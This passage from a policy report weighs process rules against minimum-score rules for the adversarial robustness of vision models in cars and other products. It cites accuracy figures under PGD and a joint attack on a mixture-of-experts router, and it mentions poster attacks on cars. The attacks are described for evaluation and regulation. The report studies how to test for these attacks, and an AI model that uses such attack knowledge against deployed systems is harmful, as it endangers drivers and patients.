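| FDA guidance | No | No | Recommended |
| US rules specific to school gun detection | None found at federal level | No | No |

The automated driving rules include performance requirements, as an expert notes in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). These requirements cover how the vehicle drives, so a car could meet them even if its model performs badly when attacked in a laboratory.

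The main argument for process rules is that nobody has agreed on how to measure robustness, since laboratories use different attacks and data. Suppose a law required at least 20% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The mixture-of-experts classifier with ordinary adversarial training would pass if tested with ordinary PGD, where it scores 22.09%, but fail if tested with the joint attack, where it scores 4.95%. If the law named PGD as the test, developers would train against PGD and might leave the router exposed. A duty to keep looking for new attacks would at least require them to respond when researchers publish a better one.

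A threshold could also cause harm. A manufacturer might give up clean accuracy to reach it, or neglect attacks that the test doesn't cover.

The argument against process rules is that a company can follow every step and still sell a weak product. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, reduces the legal article partly to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests. A developer could answer yes whether the tests showed a robust accuracy of 5% or 80%. If developers published this figure, a hospital could compare two products and a regulator could reject the worse one.

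A measured success rate also means little without enough tests. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success. That many attempts are easy to run with recorded video but slow with a car and a poster. Three drives past a sign, as in the tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, would be far too few to show that a system meets a pass mark.

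Regulators could set limits on what a product does rather than on the model's score. NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking includes tests in which a car has no reason to brake, such as driving over a steel plate. In these tests, the system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking. In the earlier example of braking for nothing, a car that loses 15 mph in two seconds slows at about 0.34 g, which would exceed that limit. Similar tests with posters and projected images would work for any kind of model, and the same limit could apply to accidental errors.

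For the models themselves, requiring developers to disclose test results seems a better first step than setting a minimum score. Developers would report clean and robust accuracy on the same videos, along with the attacks used, the attack budget, the number of videos and whether the attacks were adapted to the defences. If a model contains a router, they would also have to attack its parts separately. Buyers could use the results immediately, and regulators would have some basis for setting a minimum score later.
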